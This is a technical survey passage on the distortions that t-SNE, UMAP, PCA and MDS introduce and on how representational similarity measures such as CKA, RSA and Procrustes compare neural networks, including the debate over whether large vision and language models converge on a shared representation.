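Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier places the centres of its ten classes equally far apart. Three equidistant points fit in a plane, four need three dimensions, and ten need nine. If each centre is at 1 on its own axis and 0 on the others, the Gram matrix after centring is the identity minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/10. It has nine eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0, so the variance is spread equally over nine directions. The best two-dimensional linear view keeps 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%, and many different views keep just as much.

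Nonlinear methods face a limit too. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two of $n$ dots on the page and $D$ the largest. Draw a disc of diameter $d$ around each dot. The discs do not overlap, and together they span at most $D+d$, so their total area cannot exceed that of one disc of diameter $D+d$. This gives $nd^2\le(D+d)^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{D}{d}\ge\sqrt n-1$$

When ten equally distant points are drawn in two dimensions, the largest distance between any two is at least 2.16 times the smallest. So even if a network separates ten classes equally, some pairs will look more than twice as far apart as others. For 10,000 equally distant points, the ratio is at least 99.

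A two-dimensional plot of whole networks can also distort the distances between them. Ten networks trained from different random starts may all be about equally far from one another, but the plot will still place some closer together than others. Williams and colleagues needed about 20 dimensions to reproduce their distances between networks well. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) suits these plots because it needs only the distances between networks, but no arrangement of dots can match distances that violate the triangle inequality.

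The share of variance captured by the first two principal components varies widely between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 23,800 mouse brain cells, and the first two components captured 49.1% of the variance retained by an earlier reduction to 50 components. For 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, represented by language model activations, they captured 6.6%. PCA and MDS plots showed little structure in the paragraphs, while t-SNE and UMAP plots showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

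### Clusters and outliers in t-SNE plots

We can't tell from a tight cluster in a t-SNE plot how tight the cluster was in the original data. Bergam and colleagues trace this to a property of step 1. If we add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, each exponential is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. That factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the plot stays the same.

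Suppose inputs in the same cluster are 1 apart and inputs in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score measures this separation by taking each input's average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracting its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and dividing by the larger of the two distances. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the silhouette falls to 0.04. t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture from both sets of distances, even though the clusters are barely separated in the second.

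This property can also be useful because it lets t-SNE remove the effect of independent noise. In a high-dimensional space, such noise roughly gives each input its own extra axis, which adds the same constant to all the squared distances. CKA and Procrustes distance do not remove this effect, so a t-SNE plot can show crisp clusters where the distances those measures use are almost equal.

Bergam and colleagues also found that adding one point could hide the clusters in a t-SNE plot. They sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added a point at the overall mean, the separation disappeared. In so many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, but the mean is only about 0.7 times that distance from each of them. It therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE pulled the other points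 towards it in the plot. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed.

By contrast, t-SNE hides extreme outliers, because step 1 gives every input some neighbours, however remote the input is. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between one dot and all the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice the gap was usually below 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. A researcher who uses t-SNE to look for the extreme activations that distort CKA may therefore miss them.

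The proofs concern t-SNE. In early experiments with UMAP, weakening the clusters also barely changed the picture, but adding one point at the mean disrupted it less than with t-SNE.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Most measurements of distortion come from single-cell biology, where researchers record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. These data have the same form as a neural representation, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared two-dimensional plots with the original data in several ways.

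- They found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Reducing the data to 50 principal components also lost many neighbours.
- They ranked cell types by their distance from one another. The correlation between the rankings in the plots and in the original data was 0.4 or lower.
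- They picked out groups of cells that were all equally close together and groups that were all equally far apart. In a UMAP plot, both kinds of group were scattered in the same way.
- They merged two datasets with two different methods. The cells were mixed to a similar degree in the original space, but UMAP made one method look successful and the other look like a failure.

They also built a program that forces data into any chosen outline, including an elephant. On their two measures of distance, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

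Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result and argued that it depended on measuring only distances. They checked instead whether a cell's ten nearest dots belonged to the same cell type. The rate was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP did lose most of a cell's original nearest neighbours, but the 15% to 40% they kept is well above the 0.3% or so expected from picking ten cells at random from 3,000.

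The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured plots that emphasise clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The plots preserve which group a cell belongs to, but not how far apart the groups are. This seriously limits their use for comparing representations, because CKA, RSA and Procrustes all depend on those distances, and two t-SNE plots that look alike are therefore weak evidence of a high CKA.

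Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for finding neighbours and clusters, but they often used t-SNE and UMAP to judge distances between clusters or the density of a cluster, which these methods do not preserve. In about 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

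Jeon and colleagues judged suitability by the method alone, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. They also consider t-SNE suitable for finding outliers, citing a study of how well people did this task. This is consistent with the proof by Bergam and colleagues only if an outlier means a point that belongs to no cluster, not a point that is extremely far away.

Researchers in different fields use dimensionality reduction differently. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business. It also found that researchers used plots both to look for hypotheses and to confirm them.

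### What a plot can reveal

Plots can help researchers find things they hadn't planned to measure. De Bodt and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". In their own work, plots revealed a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data.

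Plots can explain a similarity score, as when Davari and colleagues saw which images had moved in one altered network. They also make it easy to see a curved arrangement, such as a ring of colours, that would be hard to infer from a single number. But a plot of one network does not measure its similarity to another. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte aim to compare many representations and test the differences statistically, which they distinguish from displaying one representation with a method like t-SNE.

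### Rocks, people and vision-language models

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used MDS as part of a quantitative comparison. It covered 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 types, which form 64,620 pairs. In earlier studies, people had rated how similar the rocks looked on a scale from 1 to 9. Sanders and colleagues asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to rate every pair on the same scale. For two other kinds of network, they calculated distances between activations.

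They then fitted the ratings or distances with nonmetric MDS, using Stress-1 as the measure of fit. They kept eight dimensions to match an existing space built from the human ratings. Because MDS leaves the orientation arbitrary, they used Procrustes analysis to align each model's space with the human one before comparing them dimension by dimension. Unlike orthogonal Procrustes, their version could also stretch each dimension separately, so a model could score well if its dimensions matched the human ones but were weighted differently.

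Finally, they tested the spaces on a separate experiment in which people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. A standard psychological model predicted people's choices from each rock's distance to the examples they had learned. The model had only three adjustable parameters, so its success depended mostly on the space used to measure those distances.

| Source of the space | Mean correlation with the human dimensions | Correlation for red-green hue | Variance in human choices explained |
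|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP (matches images to captions) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the space from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings contain less noise, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. The advantage nearly disappeared when they added five more rated features and let the psychological model weight each dimension. GPT-4o's space then explained 92.7% and the human space 92.1%.

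Qwen had the best average alignment but predicted choices less well than GPT-4o, so the two tests ranked the models differently. With ten dimensions instead of eight, GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80, and the share of variance explained rose from 10% to 64%. Two dimensions of random noise would add less than 1% with 360 images, so GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional space had lost. A two-dimensional plot could have lost much more information.

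Sanders and colleagues derived the vision-language models' spaces from the models' answers, not their activations, so these models' lead over CLIP and ResNet-50 may partly come from measuring them differently. They also do not report the stress values, so readers cannot judge how well eight dimensions fitted each model.

### Checks that turn a picture into evidence

- **Variance or stress.** A PCA plot should give the share of variance on each axis, and an MDS plot its stress. If the share is low, dots that overlap may be far apart on the next components, so those are worth plotting too.
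- **Neighbours.** For t-SNE and UMAP, researchers can report how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest dots. The chance level is $10/(n-1)$, or 1% for 1,001 inputs. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* offers a way to find unreliable dots and choose better settings.
- **Repeated runs.** UMAP and t-SNE plots can change from run to run, as *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, points out. A pattern should survive several random seeds and a range of perplexities or neighbour counts. Stability is not enough by itself, however, since t-SNE exaggerates weak clusters in every run.
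- **Alignment.** Two MDS plots of the same data can differ by a rotation or a reflection. To compare two networks, it is safer to align their full representations with Procrustes first and then project both onto the same two directions. Separate t-SNE plots may differ because of the optimisation alone.
- **A test on the full data.** If a plot suggests two clusters, the silhouette score in the original space measures how separate they are, and a probe tested on new inputs shows whether a simple classifier can tell them apart. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises researchers to validate what they find with UMAP by experiment.

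## Do different measures lead to different conclusions about the same networks?

Different measures often lead to different conclusions because they put pairs of networks in different orders. When the order is roughly the same, two measures can support the same conclusion even if their values differ. The ranking of recurrent networks by their similarity to recordings from monkeys depended on the measure, and larger studies have found similar disagreements for image classifiers and language models, and about whether models converge as they grow.

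### Telling families of networks apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested seven measures on 35 image models from six families. The largest family had 14 ordinary convolutional networks. The other five had four or five models each: Transformers, two hybrid designs (ConvNeXt and Swin), self-supervised convolutional networks, and self-supervised Transformers. The self-supervised models were trained without image labels. All 35 models learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in training data could not explain the results.

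The researchers assumed that a good measure should score two models from the same family higher than two models from different families. They summarised the gap as d-prime:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_w-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of scores within a family, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of scores between two families. The table gives the average for each measure. PWCCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

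| Measure | What it fits before scoring | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Nothing | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | A pairing of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | A rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Linear maps of both networks | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Linear maps of both networks, without their weakest directions | 1.02 |

Measures that allow more flexible mappings between networks separate the families less. A linear map can stretch one network's geometry to match another's, so linear predictivity depends mainly on what information the networks share. Networks trained on the same photographs may share most of that information. A researcher who used only linear predictivity could conclude that the families are much alike, while one who used only RSA could conclude that each has its own kind of representation.

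What each measure ignores cannot fully explain the disagreement, because CKA and Procrustes ignore the same changes (rotation, reflection and overall scale) and still differ by almost 1. Wu and colleagues scored Procrustes by the average correlation between units after alignment, using images that were not used to fit the alignment. That average counts weak and strong units equally, whereas the strongest directions dominate CKA, so how a measure weights variance probably matters too.

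The same team repeated the test on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Ten visual regions replaced the families, and a good measure had to match each region with the same region in other people. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the regions better than the looser mappings did. The team left out the two CCA variants, whose scores were inflated because the scans had so many measurement points relative to the number of images.

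The earlier paper *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same d-primes for four of the measures, including 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear predictivity. It comes from the same researchers and uses the same 35 models, so it is not separate evidence.

*Measuring the Measures* also reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a random pair of networks from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families. RSA reached 0.926, soft matching 0.899, Procrustes 0.898 and linear predictivity 0.814. Soft matching and Procrustes are almost tied, so the gap between their d-primes probably comes more from the spread of their scores than from how often they rank pairs correctly. The paper also acknowledges that the criterion rests on human intuition. Networks from different families may have converged, in which case a measure would be right not to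 separate them.

### Does combining the measures add information?

Wu and colleagues then combined all seven measures using similarity network fusion, a method that medical researchers developed to group patients using several kinds of data. The "networks" in the method's name are graphs, one for each measure, with the 35 models as nodes and their similarities as links.

1. For each measure, subtract every similarity from 1 to get a dissimilarity $Q_{ij}$ between models $i$ and $j$.
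2. Turn it into an affinity proportional to $\exp(-Q_{ij}^2/2\sigma_{ij}^2)/\sigma_{ij}$. The width $\sigma_{ij}$ is half the average of three numbers: $Q_{ij}$ itself and the mean dissimilarity of each of the two models from its five nearest neighbours. The width therefore adapts to how crowded each part of the graph is.
3. Make two versions of each graph. The full version $P$ keeps all the links. The sparse version $S$ keeps only each model's links to its five nearest neighbours, scaled to sum to 1.
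4. Update the full graph of each measure $v$ using the full graphs of the other measures, where $m$ is the number of measures:

$$P^{(v)}\leftarrow S^{(v)}\Big(\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{u\neq v}P^{(u)}\Big)S^{(v)\mathsf T}$$

5. Make the result symmetric, add a constant to its diagonal, and repeat step 4 several times. Then average the graphs.

The new link between two models is a weighted average of the links between their neighbours. One measure determines the neighbours, and the links are averaged across the other measures (*metasnf*, 2024).

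The fused graph had a d-prime of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. For the brain scans it reached 21.45, nearly five times the best single measure's. Averaging the seven sets of scores did not produce a similar gain. The researchers conclude that the measures contain complementary information, which fusion combines.

But averaging over neighbours sharpens clusters even when there is only one measure. If every model's nearest neighbours belong to its own family, repeated averaging makes the links within each family more alike, and does the same for the links between any two families. The standard deviations in the denominator of d-prime shrink while the means stay apart, so d-prime can grow without limit.

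A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. It has two families of three networks. In each family, one pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs have 0.4. Similarities between the families alternate between 0.3 and 0.1 in a checkerboard pattern, and each network has a similarity of 1 with itself. One round of step 4, with two neighbours per network, raises d-prime from about 2 to more than 10, even though it uses the same measure in both roles instead of combining two.

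In the real data, four of the six families have only four members, so at least one of each member's five neighbours must come from another family. Averaging then blurs the boundaries between families as well as the differences within them. The example therefore proves that diffusion (the spreading of similarity through a graph) can raise d-prime by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the 12.42 is due to diffusion.

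Running copies of a single measure through the same steps would settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report this control. They compare the fused graph with each measure's raw scores and with an average of the rescaled raw scores, neither of which went through the exponential function in step 2 or the diffusion in step 4. A second useful control would average the graphs first and then diffuse the result. *Affinity Network Fusion and Semi-supervised Learning for Cancer Patient Clustering* (2018) uses this simpler procedure, which amounts to a random walk on one averaged graph, and reports results as good as or better than those of similarity network fusion.

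The other evidence for complementary information has the same weakness. The fused similarities correlated only moderately with those of any single measure, but diffusion would also change the similarities from a single measure. *Graph Neural Networks for Breast Cancer Data Integration* (2022) describes how weak similarities usually disappear over the rounds of diffusion while strong ones grow.

RSA alone roughly separated convolutional networks from Transformers, but the fused graph grouped self-supervised convolutional networks with self-supervised Transformers instead of with convolutional networks trained on labels. This suggests an interesting hypothesis about training, but the clusters of self-supervised models changed when the researchers used CIFAR-10 images. The grouping is also hard to reconcile with the d-prime test, which treats the two kinds of self-supervised model as separate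 families.

### A benchmark without an overall winner

Family labels are only one possible standard. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with six tests, 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as networks of papers that cite one another). Two tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' accuracy and outputs. Three others rely on known differences between networks that the researchers trained differently, and the last relies on known differences between the layers of a single network.

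- **Label randomisation.** Some networks learn from correct labels and others from partly or fully random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an added clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups of networks than for others.
- **Augmentation.** Groups of networks differ in how heavily the researchers altered their training data.
- **Layer order.** Layers close together in one network should be more similar than layers far apart.

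In the first three tests, networks in a group differ only in their random seeds and sometimes in random details of their training data. A measure does well if pairs from the same group score higher than pairs from different groups. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes. A score of 1 in the first three columns means perfect separation, and chance is about 0.17 when there are five groups of five networks. The last column is a rank correlation. Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks.

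| Measure | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| One-to-one matching of units | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

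For augmentation, the order among the mappings is the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. Linear regression, the loosest mapping, separates the groups best, and matching single units separates them worst. A plausible reason is that all these networks have the same design, so much of the difference between their individual units comes from random seeds, and strict measures are sensitive to that difference even within a group. The finding that stricter measures discriminate better therefore applies to families with different designs and training methods, but not to every comparison.

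No measure ranked first in every domain. When Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures over all tests in each domain, CKA came first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, came first for vision. Orthogonal Procrustes was in the top half in all three domains but first in none. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out overall, although RSA has two of the best results in the table.

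Scaling the data also affected the results. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to size 1. For the language model BERT on film reviews, the unscaled version separated the label-randomisation groups with a score of 0.86 and the scaled version with 0.49, so the overall size of the activations evidently differed between networks that had learned the task and networks that had memorised labels. For ResNet-18 and augmentation, the scaled version did better, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.58.

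These tests are better grounded than family labels because the researchers controlled the training and checked that the networks behaved as intended. But they could not control everything a network learns, and except in the layer-order test, they compared only the last hidden layer.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

The choice of measure has mattered most in the debate over the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text.

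They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Each picture went through the vision model and its caption through the language model, so the two representations had matching rows. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models.

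The measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in one representation, and $B_i$ is the corresponding set in the other. In these comparisons $k$ was 10. A score of 0.2 means that, on average, two of a picture's ten nearest pictures have captions that are among the ten nearest to its own caption.

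Huh and colleagues chose this measure after CKA had shown only "a very weak trend". They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it also depends on the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their argument is reasonable, but using this measure limits the evidence to neighbours, whereas the hypothesis is about the whole representation.

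#### Calibrating the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests whether the trend could come from the size of the models. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper. Chance scores rise with width for CKA and Procrustes. Extra layers also create more chances of a high score, because researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and two with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920.

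The correction compares the highest score with what the same search finds when the inputs no longer match.

1. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. Find the threshold $\tau$ below which 95% of these highest scores fall, counting the real one among them.
4. Rescale the real highest score $T$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

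$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large model scores lower than the small one after calibration.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models run on the same 1,024 inputs, calibration reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. CKA with a kernel so narrow that only close neighbours count showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the paired models place the same inputs near each other but at different distances.

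The paper therefore proposes a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but still positive. Correlation measures how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how much it rises. This may explain why Huh and colleagues found the CKA trend very weak even though its raw correlation was 0.86.

#### Three replies

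*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how local those neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and two models can pick the same neighbour in a collection that small because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 inputs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

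That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their overlap as the collection grew, so a large collection does not by itself lower the score. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. For example, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise with language ability levels off for recent models.

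*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects to treating the contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA as purely local versus global, because the two measures also compare different things. Neighbour overlap uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA uses numerical similarities. To separate this difference from scale, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. The measure links all the inputs in each representation by the shortest possible set of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two trees share. After calibration, this tree overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

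The paper then gives a shared link less weight if its length differs between the two models. The weight is $\exp(-|\log a-\log b|/t)$ for lengths $a$ and $b$, each scaled by a typical distance in its own model, and a smaller $t$ makes the rule stricter. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$ and 0.39 at $t=0.1$. At $t=0.1$, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. Some fall was inevitable, but the rise in both measures with model capability also flattened as the rule became stricter.

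Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the tree measure is less global than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. If it did not, adding that link would create a loop, and removing the point's other, longer link in the loop would make the tree shorter. In the pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared between trees, so the measure's high correlation with neighbour overlap is unsurprising. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that they increase with model size.

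They also dispute the calibrated CKA result. The threshold comes from the pair of layers that scores highest on shuffled inputs, which need not be the pair that matches best on unshuffled inputs. Suppose the best-matching pair scores 0.50 on unshuffled inputs and 0.10 on shuffled ones, while another pair scores 0.45 on shuffled inputs because its activations spread over many dimensions. The threshold is then at least about 0.45, so the calibrated score is at most about 0.09. Calibrating the best-matching pair by itself would give 0.44.

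For the LLaMA family, calibrating the maximum similarity across layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Fixing the layers avoids the search for a maximum, but it could miss the layers where two models are most alike.

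On present evidence, vision and language models share coarse neighbourhoods but differ in the fine detail. The coarse agreement rises with capability among the model families first tested. Researchers have not settled whether the overall geometry converges, because the answer depends on how they choose and calibrate the layers.

### Stability across subsets of units

Some properties of a representation do not appear in any comparison of complete representations. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether two halves of a network's units arrange the inputs in the same way. The method splits the units at random, builds a table of distances between inputs from each half, and computes the rank correlation between the two tables, averaged over 30 splits. Like activation sparsity, this score describes one representation and depends on the choice of axes.

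Rotating a representation can change its stability without changing CKA. Raju rotated a representation so that its axes became its principal components. CKA with the original was 1.000, but stability fell from 0.903 to near zero. Deleting the strongest principal component from another, artificial representation lowered CKA with the original to 0.27 but barely changed stability, which went from 0.98 to 0.96.

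The overall relationship between CKA and stability depends on which representations a researcher includes. Raju examined 2,463 configurations of models and recordings from seven fields.

| Representations | Number | Rank correlation of CKA and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by noise, random projection or removal of units | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Unaltered | 237 | +0.33 |
| Compressed to their leading principal components | 948 | −0.47 |

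Pooling the three groups could give a correlation near zero simply because the positive and negative values cancel, so Raju declines to interpret a pooled figure. The two quantities are distinct but related.

CKA and stability also changed differently when Raju trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours solutions whose error changes little when the weights change slightly. Average accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%. CKA with the ordinarily trained network fell steadily to 0.925, while stability rose from 0.806 to 0.872 and then dropped to 0.851. On the harder CIFAR-100, most of the fall in CKA came with the smallest amount of sharpness-aware minimisation, where it was 0.772, compared with 0.765 at the largest.

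Stability matters most to researchers who study only some of a network's units. Raju trained probes on random halves of the units in 170 vision models and recorded how much the probes' accuracy varied between halves. Among models whose features suited the task equally well, more stable models tended to show less variation on five of six datasets. How well the features suited the task predicted this variation more consistently than stability did. On a set of flower photographs, the DINOv2 family of vision models had the lowest stability of 36 families, but its probe accuracy varied the least.

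## Which measures track how models behave?

If a similarity measure tracks behaviour, two models that are far apart on that measure should also behave differently. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt turned this idea into a test of two properties borrowed from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. A measure is sensitive if its value changes when a representation changes in a way that affects what the network can do, and specific if its value stays about the same when a change has no such effect.

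### Two checks on BERT

To check specificity, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. These models make very similar predictions on ordinary text, so matching layers should be close. However, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model when measured with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). With CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. With Procrustes, the other model's layer 7 was closer only when compared with layers four or five steps away in the same model.

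Researchers tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variance. After each deletion, they trained a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
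|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA detected a change, the probe had lost more than half of that advantage. PWCCA had the best sensitivity and the worst specificity, CKA had the reverse, and Procrustes fell between them on both.

### The rank-correlation test

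These checks assume that changing the random seed doesn't matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt used four steps to measure function instead of relying on that assumption.

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or random seed.
2. Choose a number $f$ that describes function, such as probe accuracy, and take the representation with the highest $f$ as the reference $A$.
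3. For every representation $B$, compute the distance $d(A,B)$ and the functional gap $|f(A)-f(B)|$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The best representation serves as the reference because poor representations can fail in different ways. Two models with equally low accuracy may make different mistakes, so their representations may be far apart even though the accuracy gap is zero. Even a good measure should score well below 1, because $f$ covers only one kind of function, while the distance reflects every difference between the representations.

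The researchers built four benchmarks for language models.

- **Layer depth.** The set contains all 12 layers of ten BERT models. The function is probe accuracy on film reviews or on judging whether a sentence answers a question.
- **Component deletion.** Ten BERT models lose between 0 and 767 of their 768 components. The function is probe accuracy on film reviews.
- **Fine-tuning seed.** One pretrained BERT gives rise to 100 models, which learn from different random seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. The function is accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. It ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.
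- **Both seeds.** A further 100 smaller BERT models combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The function is accuracy on stress tests involving antonyms or numbers.

The last two benchmarks concern out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. The activations, however, come from ordinary sentences.

| Benchmark | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
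| Layer depth, question probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer depth, film review probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Component deletion | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds, antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds, numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Procrustes has the best average but comes first in only one of the six rows. Its lead over CKA depends heavily on the row for component deletion, which is an artificial change. Without that row, Procrustes averages 0.523 and CKA 0.518.

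The fine-tuning benchmark showed that the original assumption about seeds was partly wrong. Models that behaved almost identically on ordinary sentences differed widely on misleading ones, and all three measures detected some of these differences from ordinary sentences alone. PWCCA detected them best and CKA worst, and the gap between the two measures was statistically significant at most layers. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that had looked like a fault in PWCCA therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

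No measure tracked behavior well when both seeds varied. On the numbers test, the correlations were not significant at most layers. Correlations were also weak for 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image, averaging 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.041 for CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt suggest that accuracy varied too little in these tests, or that variation from two sources is harder to account for. Across all the image benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.307 for CKA and 0.303 for Procrustes.

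### Comparing outputs instead of accuracy

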